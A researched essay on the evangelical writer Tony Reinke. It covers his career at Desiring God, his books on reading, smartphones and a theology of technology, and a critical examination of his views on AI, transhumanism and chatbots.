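# Tony Reinke: his career at Desiring God and his writing on technology and AI

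## From journalism to Desiring God: his career and first books

Tony Reinke is an American evangelical writer and a senior teacher at Desiring God, the ministry of the pastor John Piper. He created, produces and hosts the ministry's podcast, *Ask Pastor John*. He began his career in sports journalism. Since 2011 he has published seven books, three of them about phones, screens and technology. His work on that subject led him to address artificial intelligence.

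Reinke's part in the public discussion of AI rests on his audience; he is neither an engineer nor a safety researcher. Desiring God's *Tony Reinke Profile* reports nearly 400 million episode plays for the podcast he produces. The podcast addresses questions of theology and ethics, and as its producer Reinke helps choose and word the questions about AI that a very large Christian audience hears.

Piper was pastor of Bethlehem Baptist Church in Minneapolis for 33 years and has written more than 50 books, according to Christianity Today's *John Piper*. Through Desiring God he promotes what he calls Christian Hedonism, the teaching that people glorify God most when they are most satisfied in him. On this view, pursuing happiness does not conflict with worshipping God, provided that the person finds that happiness in God.

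Reinke holds the same teaching. In his own account of himself, which another blogger reposted as *My research interests are reflected in my seven book projects to date* (2024), he gives his position as "evangelical, reformed, credo-baptist, complementarian, continuationist, Christian hedonist". An evangelical is a Protestant who stresses the authority of the Bible, personal conversion and spreading the Christian message. Reformed theology, which Reinke also calls Calvinism, is the Protestant tradition that goes back to John Calvin and stresses God's rule over everything that happens. (The three terms in the middle of his list concern baptism for believers only, distinct roles for men and women, and the belief that gifts such as prophecy continue today. They matter less here.)

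Reformed writers use the word "providence" for God's continuous government of the world, including what people choose and make. A writer with Reinke's convictions therefore cannot treat a machine or any other invention as outside God's government, even if its inventor never thought about God.

### Sports pages, a blog and Sovereign Grace

Reinke trained as a journalist and, by his own account, started his career in sports journalism just as newsprint was going into decline. He left the industry in the late 1990s. Desiring God says he was converted at 22 and treats this as the turning point in his career. The cataloguing entry in his first book, *Lit! A Christian Guide to Reading Books* (2011), lists his birth year as 1977. His conversion therefore falls in 1999 or 2000, and he was at most 22 when he left sports journalism, so his career there cannot have been long. It is unclear whether he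 left because of his conversion.

The record of these years is thin. In describing himself, Reinke names no newspaper or school and skips from the late 1990s to 2006, when he began to blog. In a 2009 interview with the blog Exiled Preacher, he thanked former pastors in Omaha and Minneapolis. He also explained that he had started his own blog in a gap between "where I was serving" and where he expected to serve next, but did not say what the earlier service was.

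He called the blog *Miscellanies*, also the title of the notebooks of Jonathan Edwards, the eighteenth-century American theologian. Publishers sent him free books to review, which gave him more to write about. He told Exiled Preacher that good theological writing takes longer than the blog cycle allows, and that bloggers feel an impulse to post too quickly. But he loved the accountability, because readers caught his errors in front of a large audience, and this trained him to research and write with more care. He also admired Edwards's ability to develop a coherent theology in fragments, a skill he thought critical for anyone who writes theology in short daily pieces.

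In the same interview, three years before he went to work for Piper, Reinke listed the writers who had shaped him. He paired Piper with Edwards and also named Herman Bavinck (1854–1921), a Dutch theologian he had been reading heavily. He praised Bavinck for connecting doctrine to science, politics and psychology, and still ran a tribute site to him in 2024. The interviewer also quoted a note in which Edwards called the mariner's compass something God had revealed to the world that would help draw distant countries into a single community. The conversation moved on before Reinke could respond, but the idea that God is behind an invention later became central to his writing on technology.

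Blogging for fun led to his first full-time job in ministry. From 2008 to 2011 he was editorial and research assistant to C.J. Mahaney, a preacher at Sovereign Grace Ministries, a church network based in Gaithersburg, Maryland. An admirer of Mahaney wrote on the blog Worship Matters that Mahaney's greatest gifts lay in speaking, and that Sovereign Grace had hired Reinke to "capture and export" much of what Mahaney said and did, partly through a blog the two men shared. The job looks like preparation for *Ask Pastor John*, where Reinke again used his training as a journalist to bring an older preacher's words to a wider audience.

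### Changing titles at Desiring God

Reinke joined Desiring God in 2012. Most of the author notes that give his job title there are undated, but the books they list show roughly when each was written. *Tony Reinke*, from the Reformed teaching ministry Ligonier, describes his 2015 book on John Newton as forthcoming and gives his title as content strategist. Bookmate's *Tony Reinke*, where the list of books stops at 2015, gives it as content strategist and staff writer. He was a senior writer by about January 2017, when David George Moore interviewed him in *John Newton on the Christian Life*, and the reviewer Benjamin Vrbicek gave him the same title in 2019. Bethlehem College and Seminary's *Tony Reinke*, from 2022 or later, lists him as a senior teacher. Reinke used that title alone in early 2024, so he probably acquired the additional title Desiring God now gives him, "Lead Curator", after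 that.

Reinke has also been called a "non-profit journalist" through most of these changes. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, used the label in a note from 2017 or later, and Crossway, which publishes most of his books, still uses it in *Tony Reinke*. "Nonprofit" appears to refer only to his employer, which is a ministry rather than a commercial news company. Reinke comes closest to explaining "journalist" when he calls himself "an investigative journalist of practical theology", meaning that he takes questions that perplex Christians now and looks for answers among the great thinkers of church history. He adds that he uses no research assistants or ghostwriters.

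This work differs from newspaper reporting, in which a reporter tries to establish what happened from witnesses and documents and to keep personal convictions out of the story. Reinke asks how a Christian ought to live. He draws mostly on books, above all the Bible, which he sets apart from the rest, and he writes from a declared doctrine for an organisation that shares it. Readers who take "investigative" in the newspaper sense will wrongly expect him to obtain internal company documents.

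Reinke still uses some of the methods of journalism. He interviewed writers for *Authors on the Line*, Desiring God's podcast about Christian books, and he works from questions. Before he wrote *Lit!*, he listed the questions that kept coming up in his own reading, such as whether a Christian should read non-Christian books, where to find the time, and what readers gain or lose by using an e-reader. He then looked for answers in Scripture, in church history and among his friends.

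The seven books are these:

| Year | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | *Lit! A Christian Guide to Reading Books* | Why and how Christians should read |
| 2015 | *Newton on the Christian Life: To Live Is Christ* | The pastoral letters of John Newton |
| 2015; new edition 2018 | *The Joy Project* | Calvinism as an account of human happiness |
| 2017 | *12 Ways Your Phone Is Changing You* | Smartphone habits |
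| 2019 | *Competing Spectacles: Treasuring Christ in the Digital Age* | Screens and images |
| 2022 | *God, Technology, and the Christian Life* | Where technology comes from, in the Bible's account |
| 2024 | *Ask Pastor John: 750 Bible Answers to Life's Most Important Questions* | A digest of the podcast's most popular episodes |

### *Lit!* and the pull of the screen

*Lit!* came out while Reinke was living in Gaithersburg. In the foreword, Mahaney recalled that he had hated reading until his conversion. Six chapters set out a theology of books, and nine give practical advice.

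The book's theology starts at Mount Sinai, where, in Exodus, God writes the Ten Commandments on stone with his own finger. For Reinke, this event divides all literature into two genres. The first is the Bible alone, which he holds to be free of error, sufficient for faith and permanent. The second is everything else anyone has written, including bestsellers and his own book, all of which he considers fallible and temporary. He concludes that Christians should read every other book in the light of the Bible.

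Reinke ranks the Bible above other books but says Christians don't have to choose between them. He quotes the Victorian preacher Charles Spurgeon, who compared Scripture to solid gold and other books to gold leaf so thin that it takes acres of it to yield an ounce. Reinke agrees, but points out that this still makes the other books valuable.

Reinke explains how a book by an unbeliever can have value through common grace, the Reformed teaching that God gives skill, discovery and other goods to believers and unbelievers alike. The blogger Tim Challies, in *5 Reasons To Read Lit!*, notes that Reinke bases seven benefits of reading non-Christian books on this doctrine. One is that a well-made dark story can make a reader feel the despair of life without Christ in a way that the bare doctrine of sin does not. Reinke made a similar argument about inventions a decade later. He already mentions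 technology in passing here, in a passage Challies quotes, which says that God gave people imagination so that they could, among other things, "further technological progress". But he does not yet ask where technology comes from or what it is for.

Devices appear in *Lit!* mainly as competitors for the reader's time. The introduction opens with email alerts, text messages, Facebook and Twitter, and Reinke compares the attraction of lit screens to gravity, which is so constant that people stop noticing it. Screens fill the free time that books need and divide what attention is left. Reinke explains that the title refers to the light by which God lets Christians see truth and beauty, not the flicker of a phone.

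In *Lit!*, Reinke spends a whole chapter, "Driven to Distraction", on how internet habits cripple the reading of books. Starr Meade, a teacher of history and literature, summarised its reasoning in a review for Ligonier. In Meade's summary, people who skim a constant stream of small items train themselves to think in short bursts. Because a definition or a friend's opinion is always one click away, they stop working at a question and look up what someone else thinks. People who spend too much time on the internet and too little on books eventually lose the ability to concentrate for long. Reinke recommends reading books to keep up the "sustained linear concentration we need for life".

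The modest part of this is easy to accept, since people who skim all day get practice at skimming. The claim that the internet leaves minds unable to concentrate is psychological, so theology cannot settle it, and Reinke relied on other writers for it. In 2011, he worried that search results and social media encouraged people to look for quick answers before trying to think for themselves, a concern that applies even more to chatbots.

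He made a different complaint in *Lit! The Taste of Honey*, a short essay for the magazine *Books & Culture* in November 2011. He used biblical history to argue that books are better than images in the search for meaning, and wrote that things go badly when God's people trade listening for "eye candy". His examples were Adam and Eve, who turned from God's command when they saw the beautiful fruit, and Israel, which melted down its earrings to make a golden statue.

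A reader named Adam Shields objected in the comments that Reinke was wrong to call the culture postliterate, since more people were reading more than ever, and that music and the visual arts can convey truth too. The first objection doesn't quite address Reinke's concern, which was with long books and the attention they demand rather than with how much people read. The second is harder to answer. Reinke's brief essay offers only the story of the golden calf, which shows that people can worship an image but not that a painting conveys meaning less well than a novel.

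Reinke's later concerns with habit, attention and the power of images already appear in his first book, *Lit!*. One of its chapters has "Eye-Candy Culture" in its subtitle, and in 2024 he was still using similar language, describing *Competing Spectacles* as help for Christians in an age of "digital eye candy".

### The two books of 2015

*The Joy Project* is the plainest statement of the theology Reinke shares with Piper. Desiring God released it as a free download in 2015 with the subtitle *A True Story of Inescapable Happiness*. The 2018 edition includes a study guide and is subtitled *An Introduction to Calvinism*. Reinke explains how and why God saves people and puts their happiness at the centre of God's plan, combining the Calvinist doctrine of salvation with Christian Hedonism.

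*Newton on the Christian Life* was a larger research project. John Newton (1725–1807) was a slave trader who became a pastor and wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". He left more than 1,000 substantial letters of pastoral advice, each written to a particular person about that person's troubles. Reinke told Moore that his task had been to read them all and be the first to arrange them into a system. He was also interested in letters as a medium, and called them "the social media of Newton's day". Newton wanted fame as a preacher and as an author of books, but had only modest success as either. Then people passed around his autobiographical letters, which made him a celebrity. Reinke also took from Newton a warning that the thrill of an audience can be mistaken for holiness, and that only a person's private conduct shows which it is.

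The interview followed eighteen months of what Reinke called political chaos in the United States, and he said Newton had kept him sane. Newton thought that Christians who feed a political frenzy teach their neighbours that politics is the most important thing in the world. He did not want Christians to withdraw from politics, however, and he encouraged William Wilberforce to stay in Parliament, where Wilberforce fought the slave trade. Newton wanted every newspaper to run the same lead headline every day, a line from the Psalms: "The LORD reigns." Reinke, a former newspaperman, included this expression of the doctrine of providence in his book.

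## From smartphone habits to a theology of technology

Reinke's interest in technology as a subject began with his own phone. He bought an iPhone in the autumn of 2007, the year Apple released the first one, and was hooked after answering an email outside a rest stop in Iowa. By the time he published *12 Ways Your Phone Is Changing You* in 2017, he had worked online for a decade and called himself a "self-professed iPhone addict and techno-junkie". His job was to win people's attention through their screens, and he wanted to know how using his own affected his spiritual life.

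Reinke began by consulting older Christians. In July 2014 he telephoned the theologian David Wells, who told him that nobody could become a digital monk and that the big question was what constant visual stimulation does to people. Oliver O'Donovan, a Christian ethicist in Scotland, later warned him by email that media influence what people want to do, so a user with no clear purpose soon drifts. Reinke therefore asked what use of a smartphone would best help a person flourish. He told readers to settle their goals first and then decide whether the phone helped them reach those goals. He expected guilt about overuse to wear off quickly unless firmer convictions took its place.

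### Twelve changes and a survey

Reinke thinks phones both shape and reveal people's desires. He borrows the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's idea that a tool extends its user, as a fork extends the hand, and reasons that a phone extends the mind. In his view, people show what they really want by what they look at when they think nobody can see them.

The first of his twelve changes is addiction to distraction. In Crossway's *3 Reasons We're Addicted to Digital Distraction*, an extract from the book, he argues that people reach for their phones to avoid work, other people and thoughts of eternity. He takes the last reason from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, who noticed that people become unhappy without diversions because they have only themselves to think about. If Pascal was right, people wanted distraction long before phones made it easier to find.

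*12 Ways Your Phone is Changing You*, a review in Ethics and Culture, notes that Reinke arranged his chapters in pairs, working inward from the first and last. He pairs the craving for immediate approval with the fear of missing out, and the loss of literacy with a loss of meaning, since people who no longer follow whole stories miss what stories convey. He also connects ignoring the people in the room with harshness online, where users forget there is a person behind the picture.

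In April 2015 Reinke surveyed 8,000 readers of Desiring God's website. Fifty-four percent said they checked a smartphone within minutes of waking, and 73% said they were more likely to look at email and social media before their morning devotions than after them. In a later podcast episode with Piper, Reinke said that among people aged 18 to 29, more than 60% checked their phones within minutes of waking.

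Reinke acknowledged in a note that the survey was nonscientific. He recruited people through social media, so the sample probably contains too many heavy users. The answers also don't show that phones caused the habit, since some respondents might once have put off prayer to read a newspaper. But they suggest that the habit was common among the Christians Reinke was writing for.

Many readers took the book as a warning. Jeff Haanen gave it three stars in his Christianity Today review, *Your Smartphone Is Neither Cancer nor Cure-All*. He felt afterwards as if he had "a digital cancer growing in my pocket". He valued Reinke's list of questions about whether to give up the phone, which led him to delete apps and set limits. In 2020 a writer in Christianity Today named Reinke among the most notable Christian critics of the digital age.

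*Competing Spectacles* (2019) widened the subject from phones to the attention economy, in which companies make money by holding people's attention. In Center for Faith and Culture's *A Review of 'God, Technology, and the Christian Life' by Tony Reinke*, Jeff Mingee quotes a Facebook post in which Reinke grouped the book with his earlier one on phones. Reinke wrote that both deal with a problem inside the user, because the biases in technology push and pull on sinful inclinations. He gave his third book on technology a different purpose, gratitude, and hinted at a fourth on stewardship. So when Reinke called himself a tech optimist in 2022, he was not retracting his warnings about phones.

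### The missing theology

Reinke found *12 Ways* harder to write than he had expected. He told his podcast audience when his 2022 book came out that he had been unable to find "a baseline theology of technology" on which to build advice about phones. He therefore wrote a ten-page one, "A Little Theology of Technology", for the introduction to *12 Ways*. In it he reads the Bible as a story that starts in a garden and ends in a city, with God directing the technological progress in between. He defines technology as the reordering of raw materials for human purposes, a definition broad enough to include cooking.

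Reinke thought Christians without such a theology fell into one of two careless habits. Some treated suspicion of new inventions as holiness while carrying an iPhone and driving an SUV. Others bought every new Apple device without asking what it would do to them.

The gap was narrower than Reinke implies. John Dyer, who endorsed both books, had already written *From the Garden to the City*, on the place of technology in the Bible's story. Reinke also quotes Jacques Ellul, a French Christian philosopher who wrote extensively about technology and distrusted it. Reinke seems to have felt the lack of a theology that began with God's rule over invention and gave thanks for the results.

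His audiences gave him another reason to write one. In *The Impact of Technology on the Christian Life*, an interview with the C.S. Lewis Institute, Reinke (2024) recalled that parents and pastors who heard him warn about phones often wanted simply to throw the iPhone away. He started a list of such easy answers, which grew into the twelve "myths" he tries to correct in the 2022 book. They include the beliefs that God governs only virtuous technologies and that he sends the best inventions through Christians.

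A third reason came from his family. Reinke begins *God, Technology, and the Christian Life* (2022) with his grandfather, a Nebraska farmer and carpenter who left school after eighth grade. He and his five brothers held about three dozen patents between them, and the family name still appears on irrigation sprinklers across the Midwest. During the Second World War, Reinke's grandfather helped re-engineer an aiming computer for anti-aircraft guns. In 1978, when electricity costs soared, he built an aluminium windmill whose blades adjusted to the wind speed. In a Crossway podcast of January 2022, *We're Thinking about Technology All Wrong*, Reinke said he had only recently studied the patents. He said that coming from an inventive family naturally makes a person ask whether the impulse to invent honours God or is a form of rebellion against him.

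The book grew out of lectures. On 11 March 2020, Reinke was in Seattle, preparing to teach on the origins of industry in Genesis 4, when ESPN reported that the city was shutting down because of Covid-19. He wrote the book while Christians argued over whether the new vaccines were a gift or a rebellion. He would not call mRNA vaccines rebellious merely because they involved genetics, and he wanted people to ask what later treatments they might lead to.

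Reinke announced four launch events around the San Francisco Bay Area for 25 and 26 January 2022. Donors paid for hundreds of copies to give to leaders in Silicon Valley.

### From David's sling to Psalm 20

Reinke says his optimism rests on "the God who governs every square inch of Silicon Valley" and not on human beings. He argues for it from a series of biblical passages, even though he expects the story of human technology to end badly, with the fall of Babylon in Revelation.

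Reinke starts with David and Goliath to explain technology, which he defines as a technique that amplifies the powers people already have. He points out that David had both faith and technology, though some Christians use the story to set one against the other. Goliath's armour and sword suited close combat, while David attacked from a distance with a sling that concentrated the strength of his arm in one stone. David had turned down King Saul's armour because he had never practised with it, and equipment doesn't amplify a person's powers unless they know how to use it. Reinke grants that the story is mainly about God's victory. Still, if a sling counts as technology, Christians cannot reject technology as such without rejecting David's weapon.

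In Genesis 4, Cain murders his brother, and God marks him so that nobody will kill him in revenge. Cain's descendants go on to found the livestock, music and metalworking industries. Reinke infers that God protected Cain for the sake of these descendants. Genesis does not give that motive, but Reinke's main conclusion doesn't depend on it. He concludes that God brought useful inventions into the world through a rebellious family, so a Christian has no reason to trust an app more because another Christian made it.

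In Isaiah 28, a farmer knows how to plant and harvest his crops because God teaches him. Reinke thinks this teaching comes through creation. Collin Prather, a data scientist who reviewed the book for Christianity Today in *I Write Algorithms for a Living. God Doesn't Want Me to Quit* (2023), describes this teaching as a game of question and answer, in which people ask God what is possible and he answers through the material world. Reinke's favourite example is electricity. In his account, God put it into lightning, and Benjamin Franklin used a kite to find out what it was. On this view, inventors discover and combine what God has already supplied, including the sixty or so elements in a smartphone.

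Reinke calls Isaiah 54:16 the most "mind rattling" verse in the Bible on technology. In it God says that he created the smith who makes weapons and the "ravager" who destroys. If God creates weapon makers, Reinke reasons, he also creates people like Steve Jobs and Elon Musk and decides how many inventors a nation has. Reinke uses the doctrine of concurrence to explain how God can govern evil acts without being guilty of them. In Reformation21's *God, Technology, and the Christian Life*, Ty Clark quotes his explanation that God is the primary but remote cause of every human action, while the person who acts is the secondary but near cause. The verse is part of a promise that no weapon will succeed against God's people, but Reinke draws from it a general rule about inventors. Readers who don't share his doctrine of providence will want more than one verse to support that step.

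Reinke also counts nine ways in which God limits what people can make. Natural laws are one limit and economics is another. Reinke told the C.S. Lewis Institute that 95% of Silicon Valley start-ups fail within five years and that about 97% of American patents never make a profit. He finds a further limit in the story of Babel. The builders used tar, which Noah had used to waterproof the ark, and Reinke suspects they wanted a tower that could survive a second flood. God gave them different languages and scattered them, and Reinke thinks the resulting cultures still check one another. One culture may welcome facial recognition, for example, while another fears its government will use the technology for coercion.

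These limits offer uneven protection. Natural laws prevent only what is impossible, and business failure removes what nobody will pay for, so neither stops a dangerous invention that is both possible and profitable. Cultural differences can limit harm, since one society may refuse what another accepts, but rival nations have also copied each other's weapons, including nuclear ones.

Reinke draws a warning from Psalm 20, which contrasts people who trust in chariots and horses with those who trust in God. He calls the modern version of that misplaced trust the "Gospel of Technology", the belief that human invention will save people, even from death. Its believers recognise no fall into sin, only obstacles to human progress, and their furthest hope is transhumanism, the project of using technology to take people beyond their biological limits. Reinke sees a milder form in ordinary Americans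 who feel no need of God because they have a heated house and a hospital five minutes away. He wants people to thank God for the house and the hospital without expecting either to save them.

### Common grace before and after the bomb

Reinke had applied the doctrine of common grace to books in *Lit!*, and he now uses it to explain why Christians can be thankful for unbelievers' inventions. He traces the doctrine to Calvin, who he says saw two divine plans, one to save the church through special grace and one to make society, science and industry grow through common grace, with the same Holy Spirit at work in both. Reinke also credits Calvin with removing the stigma from wealth used for others and with ending the church's role as judge of scientific discoveries.

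Abraham Kuyper (1837–1920), a Dutch theologian and journalist who became prime minister, took up Calvin's idea in an age of rapid invention. Reinke dates the great change to 1863–1913, which brought electric light, aeroplanes, cars, tractors and recorded music. (He also lists photography and the telegraph, though people were already using both in the 1840s.) Kuyper saw God's Spirit at work in this progress. With two world wars and the Cold War, Protestant theologians began to describe technology mainly as a means of domination and mass destruction. Reinke thinks they neglected common grace, and he wants to recover it while keeping their legitimate warnings.

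Reinke presents this history as a theory, and C.S. Lewis is the only later writer he discusses in the Crossway interview. He admires Lewis's novel *That Hideous Strength* as a warning but thinks Lewis struggled to see anything in technology that glorified God. One novelist is weak evidence for a change across Protestant theology. Even if Reinke has the history right, later theologians may have had good reason to change their tone, since Kuyper died twenty-five years before Hiroshima and never had to explain how the atomic bomb could be a gift.

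### If God allows terrible inventions

Matt Tully, the host of the Crossway podcast, pressed Reinke on this difficulty. He asked why a Christian who believes that God rules all of history shouldn't worry about the future, given that God has allowed people to develop terrible technologies and use them for terrible evil. Reinke replied that creation depends on God for its existence and that God narrowly constrains everything people can make from it. Later he discussed the crucifixion, saying that people used metalwork and Roman methods of torture to kill Jesus and that God brought good out of the killing. Reinke calls this God "hacking" human technology.

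Tully had already granted that inventors remain under God's control, so this does not answer him. He was worried about how much harm God might permit, and Reinke sets no upper limit. In a passage that Kevin Halloran quotes in *God, Technology, and the Christian Life*, a post about the book, Reinke accepts that God may let machines "run amuck and do real damage". He then asks how many catastrophes God has already stopped, which nobody can know. The crucifixion gives Christians a reason to trust that God will bring good out of evil in the end, but not to expect that a particular weapon will do little harm, since God allowed Jesus to be killed.

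God's rule over outcomes also gives no guidance on which technologies to build, since if he governs every outcome, he governs what follows from both building a machine and refusing to build it. In a passage that Clark quotes, Reinke says the true ethical challenge is how people use new possibilities, not deciding which ones to create. He finds it hard to imagine a technology that people could not use for both good and evil, and he again gives the example of tar, which was used on both the ark and the tower. He adds that if God did not want people to discover something, he "simply didn't code it into the pattern of his creation".

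Tar is too easy an example because it has so many uses. Isaiah's smith makes a weapon "for its purpose", and a chemist who designs a nerve agent has largely decided how it will be used before anyone releases it. Reinke could reply that God may want people to discover a power and then decide not to build anything with it, but people would still need a way to decide what to build. When Tully asked him whether some ways of combining creation's materials might be wrong in themselves, Reinke answered with Babel and the cross, both examples of misuse.

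He does offer guidance elsewhere. He rejects the idea that any useful invention is good, and in the last chapter he sets out fourteen ethical convictions and recommends technology that restores what is broken. Shelf Reflection's *God, Technology, and the Christian Life* quotes his advice to "invent but not overinvent", since people who ignore the Creator's voice may pollute the world and kill themselves by accident. This advice about what to make rests on wisdom and concern for human welfare, and providence can give a Christian courage to follow it but cannot replace it.

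### Reviewers and Samuel James

Clark, who works at a technology company and calls himself a hopeful pessimist, praised Reinke for attempting a full theology of technology but objected that he treats inventions as inevitable. Clark thinks this puts all the responsibility on users and none on developers. That criticism is a little too strong, since Reinke holds people responsible for their own actions, but he does say far more about using inventions well than about developing them. Clark also thought Reinke neglected side effects. For example, air conditioning moved people indoors from their porches and changed life in cities, although nobody had misused it. Clark recommended the Amish practice of letting one member try a device and report back before the community decides.

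Other reviewers were warmer. Mingee, a pastor, found the argument compelling but warned that some readers would tire of the book's depth and long lists. Prather read it while disillusioned with his career, partly because technology companies had built powerful platforms to make money, with little deliberation. He said the book gave him a firm basis for judging his own habits and the ethical problems of his industry. A reviewer for The Gospel Coalition called it "a great start" and took comfort that God would remain in control even if AI devastated the job market. Most of these reviewers wrote for Christian publications and already shared much of Reinke's theology, so their approval is weak evidence of whether he would persuade anyone else.

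A reviewer in Reformed Theological Seminary's journal praised the contrast in *God, Technology, and the Christian Life* between the Christian gospel and the Gospel of Technology, but thought Reinke tried too hard to defend cities. That defense is central to his case. He had told Tully that a biblical theology of technology is really a biblical theology of the city, and that much of the church's pessimism about technology comes from a bias against urban life.

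Samuel James, the author of *Digital Liturgies* (2023), is more wary of technology than Reinke. *Technology Is Neither Good, nor Bad, nor Neutral*, a Clearly Reformed podcast on which both men appeared, described Reinke as a "techno-optimist" and James as more of a "techno-pessimist", or perhaps a realist. James concentrates on the form of the internet more than its content, as Pauling explains in a 2024 review of the book. According to a reviewer in Christianity Today, James argues that the practices the internet encourages can damage people's souls despite their best intentions.

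If James is right, good intentions are not enough, and Reinke's emphasis in 2022 on how people use technology leaves out part of the problem. Reinke had taken that part seriously in *12 Ways*, where he repeated O'Donovan's warning that tools can set the agenda. Reinke and James both accept that technology can be a gift from God and can also reshape people in harmful ways. They differ mainly in emphasis. Reinke thinks Christians most need to learn gratitude for technology, while James wants them to notice how the internet is forming them.

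## What Reinke has said about AI

In the Crossway interview of 6 January 2022 about Reinke's new theology of technology, Tully asked him whether AI was fundamentally different from earlier inventions. Reinke answered "Not necessarily", because AI, like any other technology, has predecessors.

In the opening chapter of the 2022 book, Reinke groups technologies by their source of power. Early tools directed the strength of people and animals, as a carriage driver's lash directs a horse. Later machines, like the minivan, ran on fuel but needed a person at the controls. Semi-autonomous systems, such as thermostat-controlled air conditioners and partly self-driving cars, can run without constant human input. AI fits easily at the end of this series, as one more step in handing work over to tools.

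### Science fiction and the wish for control

Reinke told Tully that people use the term "AI" for two things. Often they mean only powerful computers that find patterns in large amounts of data and act on them faster than a person could. His examples were self-driving cars and Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, and he said this kind of AI had already arrived. He thought it explained why China and the United States were racing to buy computer chips.

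But he considered the term "more true to its definition" when it referred to the singularity, the moment when computers become a single autonomous consciousness with a creativity their engineers never gave them. He said all jobs would then disappear, but he called this scenario science fiction. He had just read *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* by the computer scientist Erik Larson, and concluded from it that nobody had made real progress towards such a machine, which was at best "a scientific unknown".

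Reinke did not address a machine that can do most people's work without being conscious. An employer does not need the machine to be aware of its work. Other definitions of the singularity do not mention consciousness. Christ Over All's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an essay for churches, quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who defines the singularity as a period of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Reinke had been less dismissive in the book, where he wrote that computers and robots "inch their way toward autonomous intelligence" and may be heading for a time when they improve themselves without human help.

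Reinke also thinks people fear AI because they imagine the worst plausible future, which they do because having a plan for it makes them feel secure. His extreme example is the survivalist with a bunker and 1,000 pounds of dry beans, but he sees the same motive in people who want experts to tell them which jobs AI will eliminate in twenty years, so that they can learn new skills in time and "beat the system". He calls this wish for control the antithesis of faith. In his view unbelief makes it worse, because people who think there is no God must take charge of the future themselves and soon find the responsibility terrifying.

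This may describe some people well, but Reinke gives no evidence of how common the motive is, and a frightened person can still be right about the danger. Preparing for trouble also doesn't always show a lack of faith. In Genesis, Joseph stores grain for seven years because God has warned Pharaoh of a famine. A worker who retrains because AI threatens her trade is doing something similar, though she is relying on a forecast, not a warning from God.

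Reinke granted that some technology is a real problem, but he objected that Christians discuss technology only when something new alarms them. He thought the present catastrophe was that Christians receive thousands of useful inventions with hearts "simply too dull to see [God's] generosity", rather than mass unemployment or virtual reality.

### If AI took every job

In the book, Reinke imagined AI taking every job within thirty years and asked whether the church would have anything to say. He thought the scenario unrealistic and told Tully he had worked through it "just for fun". In Desiring God's *Authentic Preaching in the Age of AI* (2025), a lecture he gave at Phoenix Seminary, he described the problem as one of human value, asking where people find purpose and meaning once they are unemployable.

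Reinke writes about human value in *Why You Need a Sabbath from Your Tech*, an extract from the same book published by Crossway. It begins with Elon Musk's forecast that people will be like house cats to very intelligent machines unless they augment their brains with computers. Reinke sees this as an old demand to keep pace with machines. He cites the factory worker in Charlie Chaplin's *Modern Times*, who tightens bolts too slowly and gets dragged into the gears. He also quotes Spurgeon, who loved new gadgets but told his congregation in 1869 that people were wearing out their minds by working "like a steam-engine". Reinke answers that people think more slowly than supercomputers because God designed them with limits, and that their relevance doesn't depend on constant output. He says Christians remind themselves and everyone else of this by resting on the Sabbath.

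Reinke wrote the passage on the Sabbath with overworked people in mind, and the practice suits them. It is poorly suited to unemployment, since people without jobs have no work to stop. The belief behind it, that God made people for more than production, would still help in a world without jobs, because a church that taught it could comfort workers who felt useless. But those workers would also need an income, which a belief in human worth would not provide.

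### Transhumanism and the body

In November 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's public release, Reinke recorded an interview with the C.S. Lewis Institute, which broadcast it on 9 February 2024. He said he expected AI to become useful in medicine, law, national defence and personal productivity. He also warned that it could dehumanise its users, because "that whole technology is built from a transhumanistic worldview".

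By this he meant the belief that a person is only a consciousness. If that were true, the body would be baggage that catches viruses and dies. People would first use AI to think faster, then connect their brains to computers, then move their consciousness into the cloud to live forever. Reinke attributed the underlying idea to Musk, who had written in 2019 that a human being is "literally a brain in a vat", the vat being the skull. But Musk's remark is about perception and does not imply that anyone could survive without a brain. Reinke said transgenderism comes from the same ideology but did not explain how.

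Reinke argued against transhumanism that a person cannot be consciousness alone, because birth, baptism, the Lord's Supper and the resurrection of the dead all involve the body. He also said that he never sees Christians with cognitive disabilities in his social media feed but meets them on Sundays at church, which has no edit button. His 2022 book had already rejected the hope that engineering could eliminate death. Servants of Grace's *God, Technology, and the Christian Life by Tony Reinke* quotes a passage in which he calls death an enemy and denies that it is simply a "technical glitch."

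Reinke's history of AI is too sweeping. Christ Over All begins its history with Alan Turing, who asked in 1950 whether machines can think, and describes later researchers who built systems to find tumours in radiology images and detect credit card fraud. A person can want such systems without believing that the body is disposable. Reinke has a better case if he means only that some prominent AI builders hold transhumanist hopes. The test that Turing's paper inspired also gives him some support, since it judges a machine by conversation alone and leaves the body out.

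Even if Reinke were right about AI's roots, they would not show what it does to its users. The best argument against judging AI by its roots is his own reading of the story of Cain's family. If a technology is no worse for having an unbelieving maker, it is no worse for having a transhumanist one. His 2022 book quotes O'Donovan making a similar point, that moral questions about a new technique come from what people ask of it. *Thinking Biblically About Artificial Intelligence*, by Gaudet and Ogden, quotes the ethicist Jason Thacker, who goes further and says that a tool is not evil even if someone designed it for evil.

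Thacker's rule overlooks how designers build their ideas into a product. An essay in the Christian magazine Mere Orthodoxy attributes ChatGPT's success more to its chat format than to its training data. It also says that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, first had its model remind users that it was only a machine and later trained it to act as a "brilliant friend". Unlike a program that finds tumours, a chatbot that offers friendship may teach its users that friends don't need bodies, which is close to what Reinke fears. To show that AI dehumanises people, Reinke would need to point to features like the chatbot's friendly manner, whatever its makers believe about the soul.

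### Chatbots, devotions and sermons

Reinke had talked with many companies building AI, including Christian ones whose chatbots give biblical answers to users' questions. He thought these products encouraged a mistaken view of how Christians mature, by leading people to expect immediate fixes for their troubles. In his view, God usually works at an "agricultural pace", through seasons of pain and darkness in which many answers never come, and Christians endure those seasons with the help of other people.

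The same complaint could apply to *Ask Pastor John*, which also offers people answers to their troubles. Getting a correct answer quickly doesn't make it worse. His argument is stronger against the expectation that an answer, from a chatbot or a pastor, can replace years of growth.

By the time of the Phoenix lecture, in about March 2025, Reinke was using ChatGPT for his own devotions. He gave it his Bible reading schedule, read the four passages it supplied, and then asked it to combine them into a 2,000-word devotional on how to apply them. The accuracy and orthodoxy of the results consistently shocked him. He attributed this to AI's ability to recognise patterns, since the apostle Paul says that sound doctrine follows a pattern.

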